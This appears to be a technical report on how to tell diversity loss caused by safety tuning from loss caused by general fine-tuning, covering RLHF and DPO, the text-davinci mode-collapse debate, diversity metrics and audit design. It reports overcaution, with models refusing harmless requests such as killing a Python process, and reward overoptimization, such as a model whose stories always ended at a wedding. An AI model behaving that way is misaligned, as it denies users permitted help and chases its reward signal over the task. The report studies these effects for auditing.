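# Separating diversity loss caused by safety tuning from loss caused by general fine-tuning in language models

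## Why a drop in diversity does not by itself point to safety training

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Output diversity is how much those responses differ, on one prompt or across many. Chat assistants usually produce less diverse output than the raw models they come from. For example, ten short stories from an assistant tend to resemble one another.

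Many accounts attribute the drop in diversity to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards the responses people prefer. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a paper on measuring diversity, still describes the loss as "widely attributed to RLHF". The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* introduces it as a side effect of preference learning, but also names instruction tuning. Attributing the loss to safety training requires separate evidence. Developers do use RLHF to make models decline harmful requests, but turning a raw model into an assistant involves several kinds of training, much of it with no safety aim, and any of them could reduce variety.

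### How a base model becomes a chat model

A base model has been pretrained to predict the next token across a large body of text but has not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Given a question, it may answer, add more questions, or continue as if the question had opened a forum thread.

General fine-tuning aims to improve a model's instruction following, helpfulness, style or skill. Safety tuning aims to make the model refuse or redirect harmful requests, soften its answers to them, or avoid harmful content. Although the aims differ, developers pursue both with the same few methods.

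*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a model to reproduce example responses. About 40 contractors supplied the examples, and the dataset had roughly 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on those rankings. The reward model scores each response so that the difference between two scores is the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable.

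A model under this kind of pressure will drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. To limit that, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty, so that training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π_RL is the probability the model in training gives to y, and π_SFT is the probability the SFT model gives to y. The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

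The formula shows how preference training can narrow outputs even without a safety aim. The distribution that maximises it gives each response a probability proportional to π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r / β). Suppose two responses are equally likely after SFT, β is 0.1, and one response earns 0.5 more reward because people like it slightly more. At the optimum, that response is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. Real training stops short of the optimum but shifts probability in the same direction, whether the less popular response was dangerous or just slightly less polished.

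Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. According to *InstructionCP* (2024), it refines the model through a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired choices. Preference tuning covers both RLHF and DPO. Many current pipelines then add reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, where a program tests whether a maths answer is right or code runs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied one such pipeline, used for the open model family Olmo 3. Its reasoning branch goes through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions, DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty.

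Safety examples can enter at nearly any of these points, and a stage's name does not reliably indicate how many it contains. For InstructGPT, the best-known early RLHF model, Ouyang and colleagues chose labelers partly for their skill at spotting harmful outputs, and had them flag violent or sexual content and harmful advice. But for potentially harmful requests, they told labelers to prioritize helpfulness during training and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. InstructGPT was therefore mostly a product of general fine-tuning.

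Olmo 3's general instruction data includes safety material. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, took its general examples from that data after removing every row derived from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and every reply that opened with a refusal. To build its own safety data, the study sampled several answers to each prompt from the model being trained and used a system instruction to force one additional refusal, generated without randomness.

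The name of a training stage also does not show how it affects safety, so preference tuning cannot be assumed to be safety tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested Olmo 3 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the non-reasoning branch, the rate was 3.0% after SFT, rose after preference tuning with DPO, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning.

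A base model may already have lost some diversity before post-training begins, in which case a comparison that starts from it will miss that loss. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes mixing instruction data and reasoning traces into a late phase of pretraining because the mix improved the base model on every group of benchmarks they checked. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes training one branch of a model on safety data in the last window of pretraining.

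### The text-davinci episode

The best-known attempt to attribute lost diversity to a training method identified the wrong one. In November 2022 Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, whose original title ended in "due to RLHF". Mode collapse, a term from image generation, here means a drastic bias towards particular completions. Janus studied this bias in OpenAI's text-davinci-002 by comparing it with davinci, an older base model.

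When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer, often with over 99% probability on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly and only slightly favoured 42. Janus also tried raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before each token is drawn. The output changed little at 1.4, and at 1.9 it became incoherent before it became usefully varied.

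Janus first guessed that the model had overfitted to examples of answering controversial questions inclusively, so as not to alienate anybody, and that a question about bugs looked enough like one of those. This is close to what people now mean when they blame safety training. Janus stopped considering it a sufficient explanation after asking for message-board stories about a lawyer hired by a chatbot. The narrator kept walking out at the same point, and it is hard to see which training example would have taught that.

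Within two weeks, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the claim that text-davinci-002 had been trained with RLHF. Commenters had found in OpenAI's documentation that the model was instead trained by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The later text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* also explains. Janus had discussed text-davinci-002's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

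A commenter asked Jan Leike, one of the leads of the InstructGPT project, which models had written the highly rated samples used for supervised fine-tuning. He answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, supervised fine-tuning would have taught the new model to imitate them. RLHF might therefore have been partly responsible for the drop in diversity, and knowing the last training step is not enough to tell whether it was.

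In March 2023, a follow-up from researchers at Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 with code-davinci-002, which commenters had identified as their real base model. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, the RLHF model. The researchers also measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. Across four random-number prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. The walking-out story also appeared in six of ten completions from plain davinci, though at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.

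The follow-up also gave a theoretical reason to expect less collapse from RLHF, because the KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model and ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually has no such penalty. This seems only partly right. In Ouyang and colleagues' formula, the penalty measures distance from the SFT model, not the base model, so it protects the diversity that remains after SFT but does not restore what SFT removed. The follow-up conceded that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, released after the post was written, showed an RLHF model with lower entropy.

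Its evidence was also weak because it rested on a handful of prompts, as its authors acknowledged, and because next-token entropy can miss the sameness of whole texts, as a commenter pointed out. The commenter cited an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that the company had accidentally over-trained to produce positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party no matter how they began. Such a model might still look varied word by word, since a story can reach a wedding in many ways. The same commenter found text-davinci-003 far narrower than text-davinci-002 at poetry, the reverse of the random-number result. One author replied that he had tried comparing whole completions through embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, but had given up because similar completions had embeddings that were far apart.

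Nobody can now rerun the comparison through OpenAI's API, because both text-davinci models went offline on 4 January 2024 under the timetable in OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. There is decent evidence that RLHF training of text-davinci-002 did not produce the 97, but not much evidence about RLHF in general and none about safety tuning. Both sides were arguing about training methods, and neither compared models that differed only in their safety data.

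### Total loss and safety share

An audit therefore has to compare the diversity of the model's responses with what it would have been if the developers had left out only the safety tuning.

Comparing the base model with the chat model gives a different quantity, the total loss:

total loss = D_base − D_chat

where D is a diversity score. The total mixes the effect of general fine-tuning, the effect of safety tuning, and their interaction. To pull out the safety part an auditor needs a third model, one trained like the chat model but without the safety examples (building it takes some care). Then

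safety share = (D_without safety − D_chat) / (D_base − D_chat)

Because general fine-tuning and safety tuning interact, the share of diversity loss attributed to safety tuning depends on whether its effect is measured with or without general fine-tuning. In an invented example, a base model gives 10 distinct acceptable answers to a question. General fine-tuning alone cuts that to 5, safety tuning alone cuts it to 7, and the two together cut it to 4, for a total loss of 6. Leaving safety tuning out of the full pipeline restores one answer, so its share of the loss is one sixth. Yet safety tuning applied directly to the base model removes 3 answers, which is half the total. Both figures are correct, and they differ because general fine-tuning already removes most of the answers that safety tuning would. The one-sixth figure is the relevant one for a deployed chat model, since nobody proposes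 to deploy a base model with only safety tuning.

An auditor also cannot tell how much of the loss safety tuning caused from the name of the stage where diversity fell. Karouzos and colleagues compared two branches of Olmo 3 that went through the same sequence of methods on different data, and the main drop came at a different stage in each. They criticize earlier work for attributing the collapse to particular methods without separating the effect of the method from that of the data. This criticism also applies to claims about safety tuning, which is defined by its data and aims.

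### Three readings of a drop

A lower diversity score is not yet a harm, whichever training caused it.

A drop in diversity sometimes means that the model makes fewer errors. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a maths problem, where the ideal model returns the one correct answer rather than a varied range of wrong ones. Karouzos and colleagues tested for this on six tasks with checkable answers by drawing 16 responses per prompt and computing diversity over all responses and over the correct ones only. If the drop disappears among correct responses, the model has lost only variety in its mistakes. The share of the drop that remained among correct responses was 83.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions, but only 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The method needs at least two correct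 responses to a prompt, so it provides little data where the base model nearly always fails.

The diversity loss that remained on IFEval is narrowing, which means the model stopped giving some acceptable responses that it used to give. Most critics have this kind of loss in mind, but a falling diversity score is not enough to establish it. Lake and colleagues sampled five responses per question from the base and chat versions of Llama 2, a model family from Meta. On 434 questions about controversial topics, the overlap in word stems between responses to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base version to 0.36 in the chat version. But the chat responses were also about eleven times as long, and they much more often presented both sides where the base model had mostly said yes or no. Much of the variety that had been spread across separate base responses now appeared within each chat response.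 Base responses with content that the chat model lacked also tended to be unhelpful, although GPT-4 rated the helpfulness and, as a chat model itself, may favor the kind of response that chat models give. The finding is also more reassuring for someone who reads one answer about a factual dispute than for someone who wants twenty different plots.

A good deal of the rise in overlap comes from behaving like an assistant, which the base model can do without further training. When Lake and colleagues added a few example question-and-answer pairs to the base model's prompt, overlap on a second set of 50 open-ended questions rose from 0.11 to 0.24, compared with 0.34 for the chat model.

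On harmful prompts, a drop in diversity may be what the developers wanted. A base model asked for help with a crime might produce instructions, a news story or a joke, while a safety-tuned model gives much the same refusal each time. Counting this drop as damage would inflate the share of damage attributed to safety tuning. The unwanted effect to look for is spillover, an effect of safety tuning on prompts that are not harmful, such as a refusal to write a murder mystery. The stock reply to "are bugs real?" also looks like spillover, and Janus at first thought it was something similar. A control model trained without the safety data could have tested that guess.

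## Choosing a measure of diversity and a standard to compare it with

The formula for the safety share works with any diversity score D, but for the same model, one common score can show a gain in diversity where another shows a loss. Before sampling, an auditor has to decide what counts as a difference between two responses and how much difference a good model should show.

### Measures of wording

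The cheapest measures compare only words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. An auditor can pool the K responses a model gave to a prompt and work out what share of their n-grams are distinct, but that share falls as text gets longer, because common words keep coming back. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number to expect in a text of that length:

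EAD_n = U / ( V · (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T) )

U is the number of distinct n-grams, T the total number, and V the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary. The denominator is the number of distinct items expected in T random draws from V equally likely items. In their study of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues average EAD over n from 1 to 5. The correction is only partial because real tokens are far from equally likely. Pooling also mixes repetition within a story with repetition across stories, so a model that repeats one phrase throughout a single story can score as low as a model that uses the phrase once in every story.

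Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how far a text overlaps with reference texts. Each response takes a turn as the text, with the other K − 1 as references:

self-BLEU = (1/K) · Σ_i BLEU(o_i ; all o_j with j ≠ i)

BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p_n is the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the references, and b is a penalty for responses shorter than the references. High self-BLEU means low diversity. The score rises with K because each extra response gives the others more n-grams to match, so an auditor can compare self-BLEU scores only if they use the same K.

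Neither measure accounts for meaning, so a model scores as varied if it tells one joke in ten different wordings and as repetitive if it gives ten different answers in the same sentence frame.

### Measures of meaning

Embedding distance compares the responses' embeddings, which an encoder model produces. If e_i is the embedding of response i, scaled to length 1, then

D_emb = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) · Σ_{i<j} cos(e_i, e_j)

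which is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. A value of 0 means the responses all landed on the same point, and a value near 1 means they have little in common. The result is only as good as the encoder. Encoders trained on prose are doubtful for programs, for example, so Karouzos and colleagues added a second encoder built for code.

An average can also hide how the responses are arranged. Suppose four responses form two pairs of exact duplicates, and the pairs have nothing in common. Two of the six similarities are 1 and four are 0, so D_emb is 0.67. Four responses that all differ moderately, with a similarity of one third between every pair, also give 0.67. The Vendi score tells these cases apart. It starts from the K × K table of pairwise similarities, divides it by K, and takes the eigenvalues λ_i, which sum to 1 and give the weight of each independent direction in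 which the responses vary:

VS = exp( −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i )

This measure gives the effective number of distinct outputs, from 1 when all responses are identical to K when none resemble each other. The duplicated pairs score 2.0 and the four moderately different responses score 3.5. If both measures use the same embeddings, they also share the encoder's mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues point out that agreement between them is expected and is not independent confirmation.

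Contradiction-based diversity uses a classifier for natural language inference (NLI), which estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair, s_ij is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders, and

D_NLI = 1 − (average of s_ij over all pairs)

Mutual entailment gives 0, unrelated claims give 1, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments. This measure suits contested questions, where opposite answers can have similar embeddings. It works poorly for responses that differ without disagreeing, since a pair of unrelated plots scores as neutral, and so does a pair of unrelated recipes. Karouzos and colleagues also could not tell whether contradictory answers to value-laden questions reflected a real range of stances or incoherence.

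Another approach sorts the responses into clusters with the same meaning, for example by putting two together when each entails the other. The auditor then reports the number of clusters, or the entropy

H = −Σ_c (m_c / K) · log(m_c / K)

where m_c is the number of responses in cluster c. The count treats a cluster with one response like a cluster with fifteen, while the entropy takes sizes into account. Both depend on where the auditor draws the line between "same" and "different", and neither records how far apart the clusters are. A cat story and a dog story count as two clusters, and so do a cat story and a tax return.

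None of these scores shows which responses disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues note that a model could score high after dropping whole viewpoints, or score low while keeping the stances that matter most.

### How the choice can reverse the verdict

Suppose two models each give four answers when asked what to do on a rainy Sunday. Model A answers "Bake some bread", "Make a homemade loaf", "Visit a museum" and "Call an old friend". Model B answers "Try baking bread", "Try visiting museums", "Try calling friends" and "Try learning chess".

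Model A used 14 words, 13 of them distinct. In a text this short, the EAD denominator is almost exactly T, so A's score for single words is 13/14, or 0.93. Model B used 12 words, 9 of them distinct, for a score of 0.75, so A is more diverse in wording.

Suppose an encoder assigns a similarity of 0.9 to A's two bread answers, which are paraphrases, and 0.2 to every other pair within either set. Model A's average similarity is (0.9 + 5 × 0.2) / 6 = 0.32, so its embedding distance is 0.68. Model B's embedding distance is 0.80. For the Vendi score, A's eigenvalues after division are 0.52, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.03, which gives 3.0 effective answers. B's are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives 3.8.

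| Measure | Model A | Model B | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, single words | 0.93 | 0.75 | A |
| Embedding distance | 0.68 | 0.80 | B |
| Vendi score | 3.0 | 3.8 | B |
| Meaning clusters | 3 | 4 | B |

The same reversal occurs in real models. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 stories per prompt from Olmo 3's base model and from its two finished models, Think (reasoning) and Instruct (non-reasoning). They removed the reasoning text before scoring.

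| Story prompts | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| NLI diversity | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

Post-training more than tripled the stories' diversity as measured by EAD but reduced it by over 60% as measured by embedding distance, so an auditor who used only EAD would miss the loss. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied wording to express much the same content.

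Part of the gap in EAD may come from repetition in the base model's stories. Base models sampled at low temperature tend to fall into loops, and a loop within one story lowers EAD even if the 16 stories have nothing in common. The study sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. At 1.0, the base model's EAD on these prompts was 0.36, so the lower temperature explains some of the rise but not most of it. The near-flat NLI score is also weak evidence that the plots stayed varied. The classifier works on single sentences, so the study compared sentences by position, and the twelfth sentences of two stories will rarely entail each other even if the plots match. Embedding distance and the Vendi score seem to be better measures of plot variety here, and both fell steeply.

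Where diversity measures disagree, human judgment would be the natural way to decide between them. Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant tested diversity metrics in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2021), which Karouzos and colleagues cite for the finding that automatic metrics lag behind human judgments. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the responses, especially in those cases.

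Length also complicates the comparison, because chat models often write far more than base models do. Karouzos and colleagues report that output length does not explain their ordering, but their check pools all models and compares average length and diversity between tasks, so it cannot rule out an effect of length between two models on the same task. Cheng, Tian and Xu, in *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*, argue that studies of aligned models have overlooked this confounder. They propose Canopy Entropy, the total entropy H(N, Y | X) of a response's length N and its text Y given the prompt X. In their experiments, aligned models showed a stronger tendency for longer outputs to carry more entropy per token, even where total entropy fell. After controls for model family, task, prompt and length, the link between entropy per token and semantic diversity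 was nearly three times as strong in aligned models. If that holds up, an equal drop in token entropy does not mean an equal drop in varied content, and next-token entropy, which the Conjecture follow-up relied on, is a poor basis for comparing a base model with a chat model.

### One prompt or many

These scores usually measure diversity among repeated samples on one prompt, and studies then average them over prompts. To measure diversity across prompts, an auditor takes one response to each of many prompts and scores that set. A model can have one kind of diversity without the other. If it gives each question its own fitting answer and repeats that answer every time, it has no diversity on any single prompt but plenty across prompts. OpenAI's over-trained model may have had the opposite problem. Its stories always reached a wedding party, whatever the prompt, but the events leading there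 may have varied between samples on the same prompt.

An audit should report diversity among responses to the same prompt separately from diversity across responses to different prompts, and it should use the same prompts for every model. If it pools all the responses, differences between the prompts will dominate the score. Karouzos and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Robert Kirk and colleagues that RLHF reduced both kinds of diversity, but their own results cover only repeated samples from the same prompt.

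### How much diversity is right

The right amount of diversity depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts tasks by their aim. Where the aim is factual accuracy, variation in the answer is error. In creative work and brainstorming, variation is the goal, and where the aim is fair representation, sameness erases groups. Where the aim is safety, a model should behave consistently however someone phrases the request. One prompt can involve several of these aims. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs a range of treatments, but the facts about drug interactions and safe doses should not change from one sample to the next.

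Dhingra's scheme also helps with the choice of measure. A coding task may tolerate any amount of variation in syntax as long as every program gives the right result, so a fall in EAD means little for that task. In dialogue, conversations should vary between users but stay consistent for each user, so the unit of comparison also depends on the purpose. The scheme indicates whether more or less diversity is better for each task, but not how much, so an auditor couldn't use it to decide whether seven kinds of story are enough.

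A sample of human answers can supply the quantity. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with the population whose answers it should imitate. Their measure is collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

C(π) = Σ_a π(a)²

where π(a) is the probability of answer a. The inverse, 1/C, is an effective number of answers. Ten equally likely answers give C = 0.1 and an effective number of 10. Long texts almost never match exactly, so for those the measure becomes the expected similarity between two responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. If cosine similarity stays within that range, this is simply one minus the embedding distance.

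Collision probability depends mostly on common answers. Suppose a model gives one answer half the time and each of fifty others 1% of the time. If half of the rare answers disappear and the rest double in probability, the effective number falls only from 3.92 to 3.85. An auditor who cares about unusual answers should count clusters as well.

The scale of the score also affects the safety share. In the earlier invented example, a base model gave 10 answers, general fine-tuning alone left 5, and the full pipeline left 4. If each model's answers are equally likely, the safety share is 17% when D is the effective number, 24% when D is entropy, and 33% when D is one minus the collision probability. An auditor should therefore fix the scale before seeing results and name the measure when reporting the safety share, which is hard to interpret without it.

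To compare a model's distribution q with the human target p, Skobelev and colleagues take the collision ratio

R = C(q) / C(p)

R = 1 means the model is as diverse as the target, the people it imitates. At R = 2, it has half as many effective answers as the target, which the paper calls mode collapse. When R is below 1, the model is more diverse than the target, which the paper calls over-dispersion.

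### Why fine-tuning can miss the target in either direction

Training on a limited sample produces a somewhat different model each time. Skobelev and colleagues break the average ratio over many such runs into parts:

E[R] = 1 + (1 / C(p)) · [ variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b ]

The variance term adds up how much each answer's probability varies between runs. The bias vector b is the average trained distribution minus the target, and ‖b‖² is its squared length. The last term, called target–bias alignment, is positive when the errors favour answers that are already common and negative when they favour rare ones.

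The first two terms can only raise R. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and half of all training runs produce a 70–30 split while the other half produce 30–70. The average matches the target, so b is zero, but each model has a collision probability of 0.58 against the target's 0.50, and R is 1.16. The alignment term can be negative and outweigh the other two, which lowers R. If people split 90–10 and an undertrained model is still at 50–50, the squared bias is 0.32 and the alignment term is −0.64, so R falls to 0.61.

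The variance term matters in an audit of safety tuning because a small fine-tuning set can reduce a model's diversity through sampling noise alone, whatever its examples are about.

Skobelev and colleagues checked the decomposition on two artificial languages with known probabilities, training 10,000 small models on each. In one language, the models started from random weights and were over-dispersed at the smallest sample sizes and too repetitive at most others. In the other, the models had first learned to favour 32 common tokens. After training on 500 sequences, their average R was about 4.5, mostly because of variance between runs. The alignment term accounted for at most 31% of the excess in this language, so the initial preference for common tokens was not the main cause.

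They also prove a limit on how far diversity can be off. For any similarity measure between 0 and 1,

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

Here KL(p ‖ q) is the divergence of the model from the target, which equals the model's average prediction loss on the target minus the lowest possible loss. The proof uses the fact that collision is the average of a number between 0 and 1 over pairs of responses, so it cannot differ between two distributions by more than the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence for pairs, and the divergence for pairs is twice that for single responses.

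A model that predicts the target perfectly therefore has the right diversity, but the bound is loose for imperfect models. If the target has 10 effective answers and the KL divergence is 0.01, the bound guarantees only that the model has at least 5. The bound guarantees nothing once the divergence reaches 1, which usually happens with long texts because the divergence adds up over tokens. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no useful number for their experiment on programs.

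### The survey and programming results

Their experiments on human data used four Gemma and Qwen models with at most 4 billion parameters each. All four were already instruction-tuned, so the "before" results come from chat models, not base models as this report uses the term. The researchers fine-tuned them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

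Each survey prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, education and region or country, then asked a multiple-choice opinion question. The questions came from the US General Social Survey (GSS), the American National Election Studies (ANES) and the World Values Survey (WVS). The human collision probability was the share of respondent pairs within a demographic group who chose the same option.

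For programming they used CodeNet, a collection of solutions to contest problems. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the team compared these with Python submissions that the contest judges had accepted. Similarity between two programs was

k = 1 − d / (n₁ + n₂)

where d is the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the trees. Comments, formatting and variable names have no effect.

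| Median R | GSS before | WVS before | ANES before | CodeNet before | CodeNet after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.035 | 0.971 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.637 | 0.974 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.740 | 0.915 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 0.844 | 1.003 |

On the surveys, three of the four models started with roughly one third to two thirds of the human diversity. After fine-tuning on the largest datasets, every median ratio of model to human diversity was between 0.99 and 1.02. All twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of 1 once the training set exceeded roughly 3,000 examples. Qwen3.5-2B started close to 1 but first got much worse, and its ratio on the GSS rose to 2.22 with small training sets before it came back down.

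A model could match the variety of human answers while favoring different opinions, so the researchers also measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the human answers. The median fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The human target included people whose answers were in the training data, but ratios stayed between 1.03 and 1.08 against respondents left out of both training and validation. The survey result seems reliable for small models choosing from a list of options.

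The CodeNet models started on both sides of R = 1, and all four medians ended closer to it, although gemma-2-2b-it was already very close and crossed to the other side. The evidence for over-dispersion is weaker than it looks in the table, because R covers only programs that Python can parse. Before fine-tuning, Python could parse only 43% of the output from Qwen3.5-2B and 13.5% from Qwen3.5-4B, the two models that looked too varied, against 95% or more for the Gemma models. Qwen3.5-4B also ran with its reasoning mode on by default, under a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the researchers caution that settings were not matched across models.

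Even so, Qwen3.5-4B was well short of human diversity on opinions and apparently above it on code. A single diversity figure would have hidden this difference. Skobelev and colleagues also describe their conclusions as specific to the metric, because measures of form and measures of content capture different things.

The study's title is broader than its experiments can support for chat models in general. Fine-tuning moved diversity towards the human level because the training data were a large sample of human answers. Much chat training data comes from a few other models, and a model that learns such data perfectly will be only as diverse as those models. Preference tuning methods such as RLHF and DPO aim at a distribution tilted towards high reward, so a gap from the human level can remain even with unlimited data. The researchers note this but do not test it.

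An auditor can use the diversity of human answers to check whether the base model is a suitable standard. If the base model's answers are more varied than the human answers, part of the total loss brings the model closer to the right level and should not count as damage. For most prompts, no human sample exists, so the base model is the only standard available and the auditor has to separate errors from acceptable answers in another way.

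### Quality-filtered diversity

One way is to compare the diversity of all K responses to a prompt (D_a) with the diversity of the correct ones alone (D_c), as Karouzos and colleagues did. The gap D_a − D_c reflects variety among errors.

The filter can remove most of the measured loss. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, D_a as embedding distance was 0.411 for the Olmo 3 base model and 0.093 for Instruct. D_c fell only from 0.123 to 0.091, so nearly all of the apparent loss came from wrong programs. However, the base model's D_c is uncertain, because the study lists that model's HumanEval accuracy as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another, and at either rate D_c covers a minority of the problems, probably the easier ones.

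One weakness of this method is that each model's D_c covers only the prompts that the model can handle, so two models' averages may describe different prompts. Skobelev and colleagues had the same problem with unparseable programs and recomputed R using only problems with at least two usable outputs both before and after fine-tuning. An audit of safety tuning should likewise use only prompts that the base, chat and control models can all answer. Vendi scores and cluster counts also tend to grow with sample size, so a model with eight correct answers looks less diverse than an equally varied model with fifteen. Drawing the same number of correct responses from each model removes that bias.

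Stories and opinions have no correct answer, so the filter needs a human or model judge to decide which responses are acceptable. A judge that prefers the polished style of chat models will reject unusual but acceptable base-model responses, making the loss of diversity look smaller than it was.

Responses need to be filtered for acceptability even on open-ended prompts, because refusals can inflate the diversity score. Suppose a model's answers to a harmless request have an average similarity of 0.7, which is an embedding distance of 0.3. After safety tuning, the model refuses half the time. If the refusals have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.1 to the real answers, the average distance rises to 0.54, even though safety tuning added only a stock refusal. Counting refusals of harmless requests as unacceptable responses keeps them out of the diversity score, and the auditor can report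 the refusal rate separately.

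## Choosing prompts and sampling settings

The diversity score an auditor gets depends on the prompts and sampling settings as well as the measure. Poorly chosen prompts or settings can make training appear to reduce diversity when it didn't, or hide a loss that training caused.

### Five groups of prompts

An audit needs several kinds of prompt because the right amount of diversity depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight types by which differences between responses a user would find meaningful. For example, "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, but "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many, and a model that always names Spain has lost the others. The scheme has no category for harmful requests, so an audit of safety tuning needs to sort its prompts differently.

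| Prompt group | Example | What a drop usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Help with a burglary | The model refuses consistently, as its developers intended |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding | How to kill a Python process | Refusals or stock warnings have spread to harmless requests |
| Open-ended and harmless | Tell me a riddle | The model has stopped giving some acceptable responses |
| Contested values | Whether to challenge a team leader | The model favours one view, and may or may not still be able to argue for others |
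| One right answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | The model makes fewer errors |

Only a drop in diversity on harmless prompts can show spillover, and an auditor needs a control model to tell whether safety tuning caused the drop. Harmful prompts are still worth including to check that the safety tuning worked. If the safety-tuned model refuses them no more often than the control model does, a lack of spillover on harmless prompts is only weak evidence that safety tuning preserves diversity there.

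The Python example comes from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which describes how models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones on the surface. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names two benchmarks made of such prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a third, XSB, with 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones. For some types of prompt, its creators made the unsafe version by removing or changing whatever made the original safe. These pairs are useful in an audit because the topic and most of the wording stay the same. But benchmark designers choose the harmless prompts to provoke refusals, so spillover on them is a poor guide to spillover on ordinary requests, which has to be measured on the open-ended group.

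Questions with one right answer can still allow several methods. If an auditor scores the diversity of whole worked solutions to a maths problem, a drop in that score may mean that the model has lost a valid method.

An auditor who uses a language model to judge whether two responses differ should tell it which differences matter for that kind of prompt. Jain and colleagues tested such judges against 11 people who labelled 105 pairs of responses as the same or different. The judges' scores correlated with the majority vote at 0.90 or higher, compared with about 0.8 for embedding distance and about 0.65 for a measure of vocabulary. These results are encouraging, but the test was small, with only 15 pairs for each type of task, and it left out maths methods.

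### Settings that must match

Every model in the comparison needs the same temperature and top-p. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p and drops the rest. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 in their Olmo 3 study.

The same sampling settings can affect models differently, though. Suppose a base model splits 60–40 between two ways of opening a story, and a tuned model splits 90–10. A temperature of 0.6 sharpens these splits to about 66–34 and 97.5–2.5. A top-p of 0.95 then removes the tuned model's second opening entirely, although the model would use it in one story out of ten at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit.

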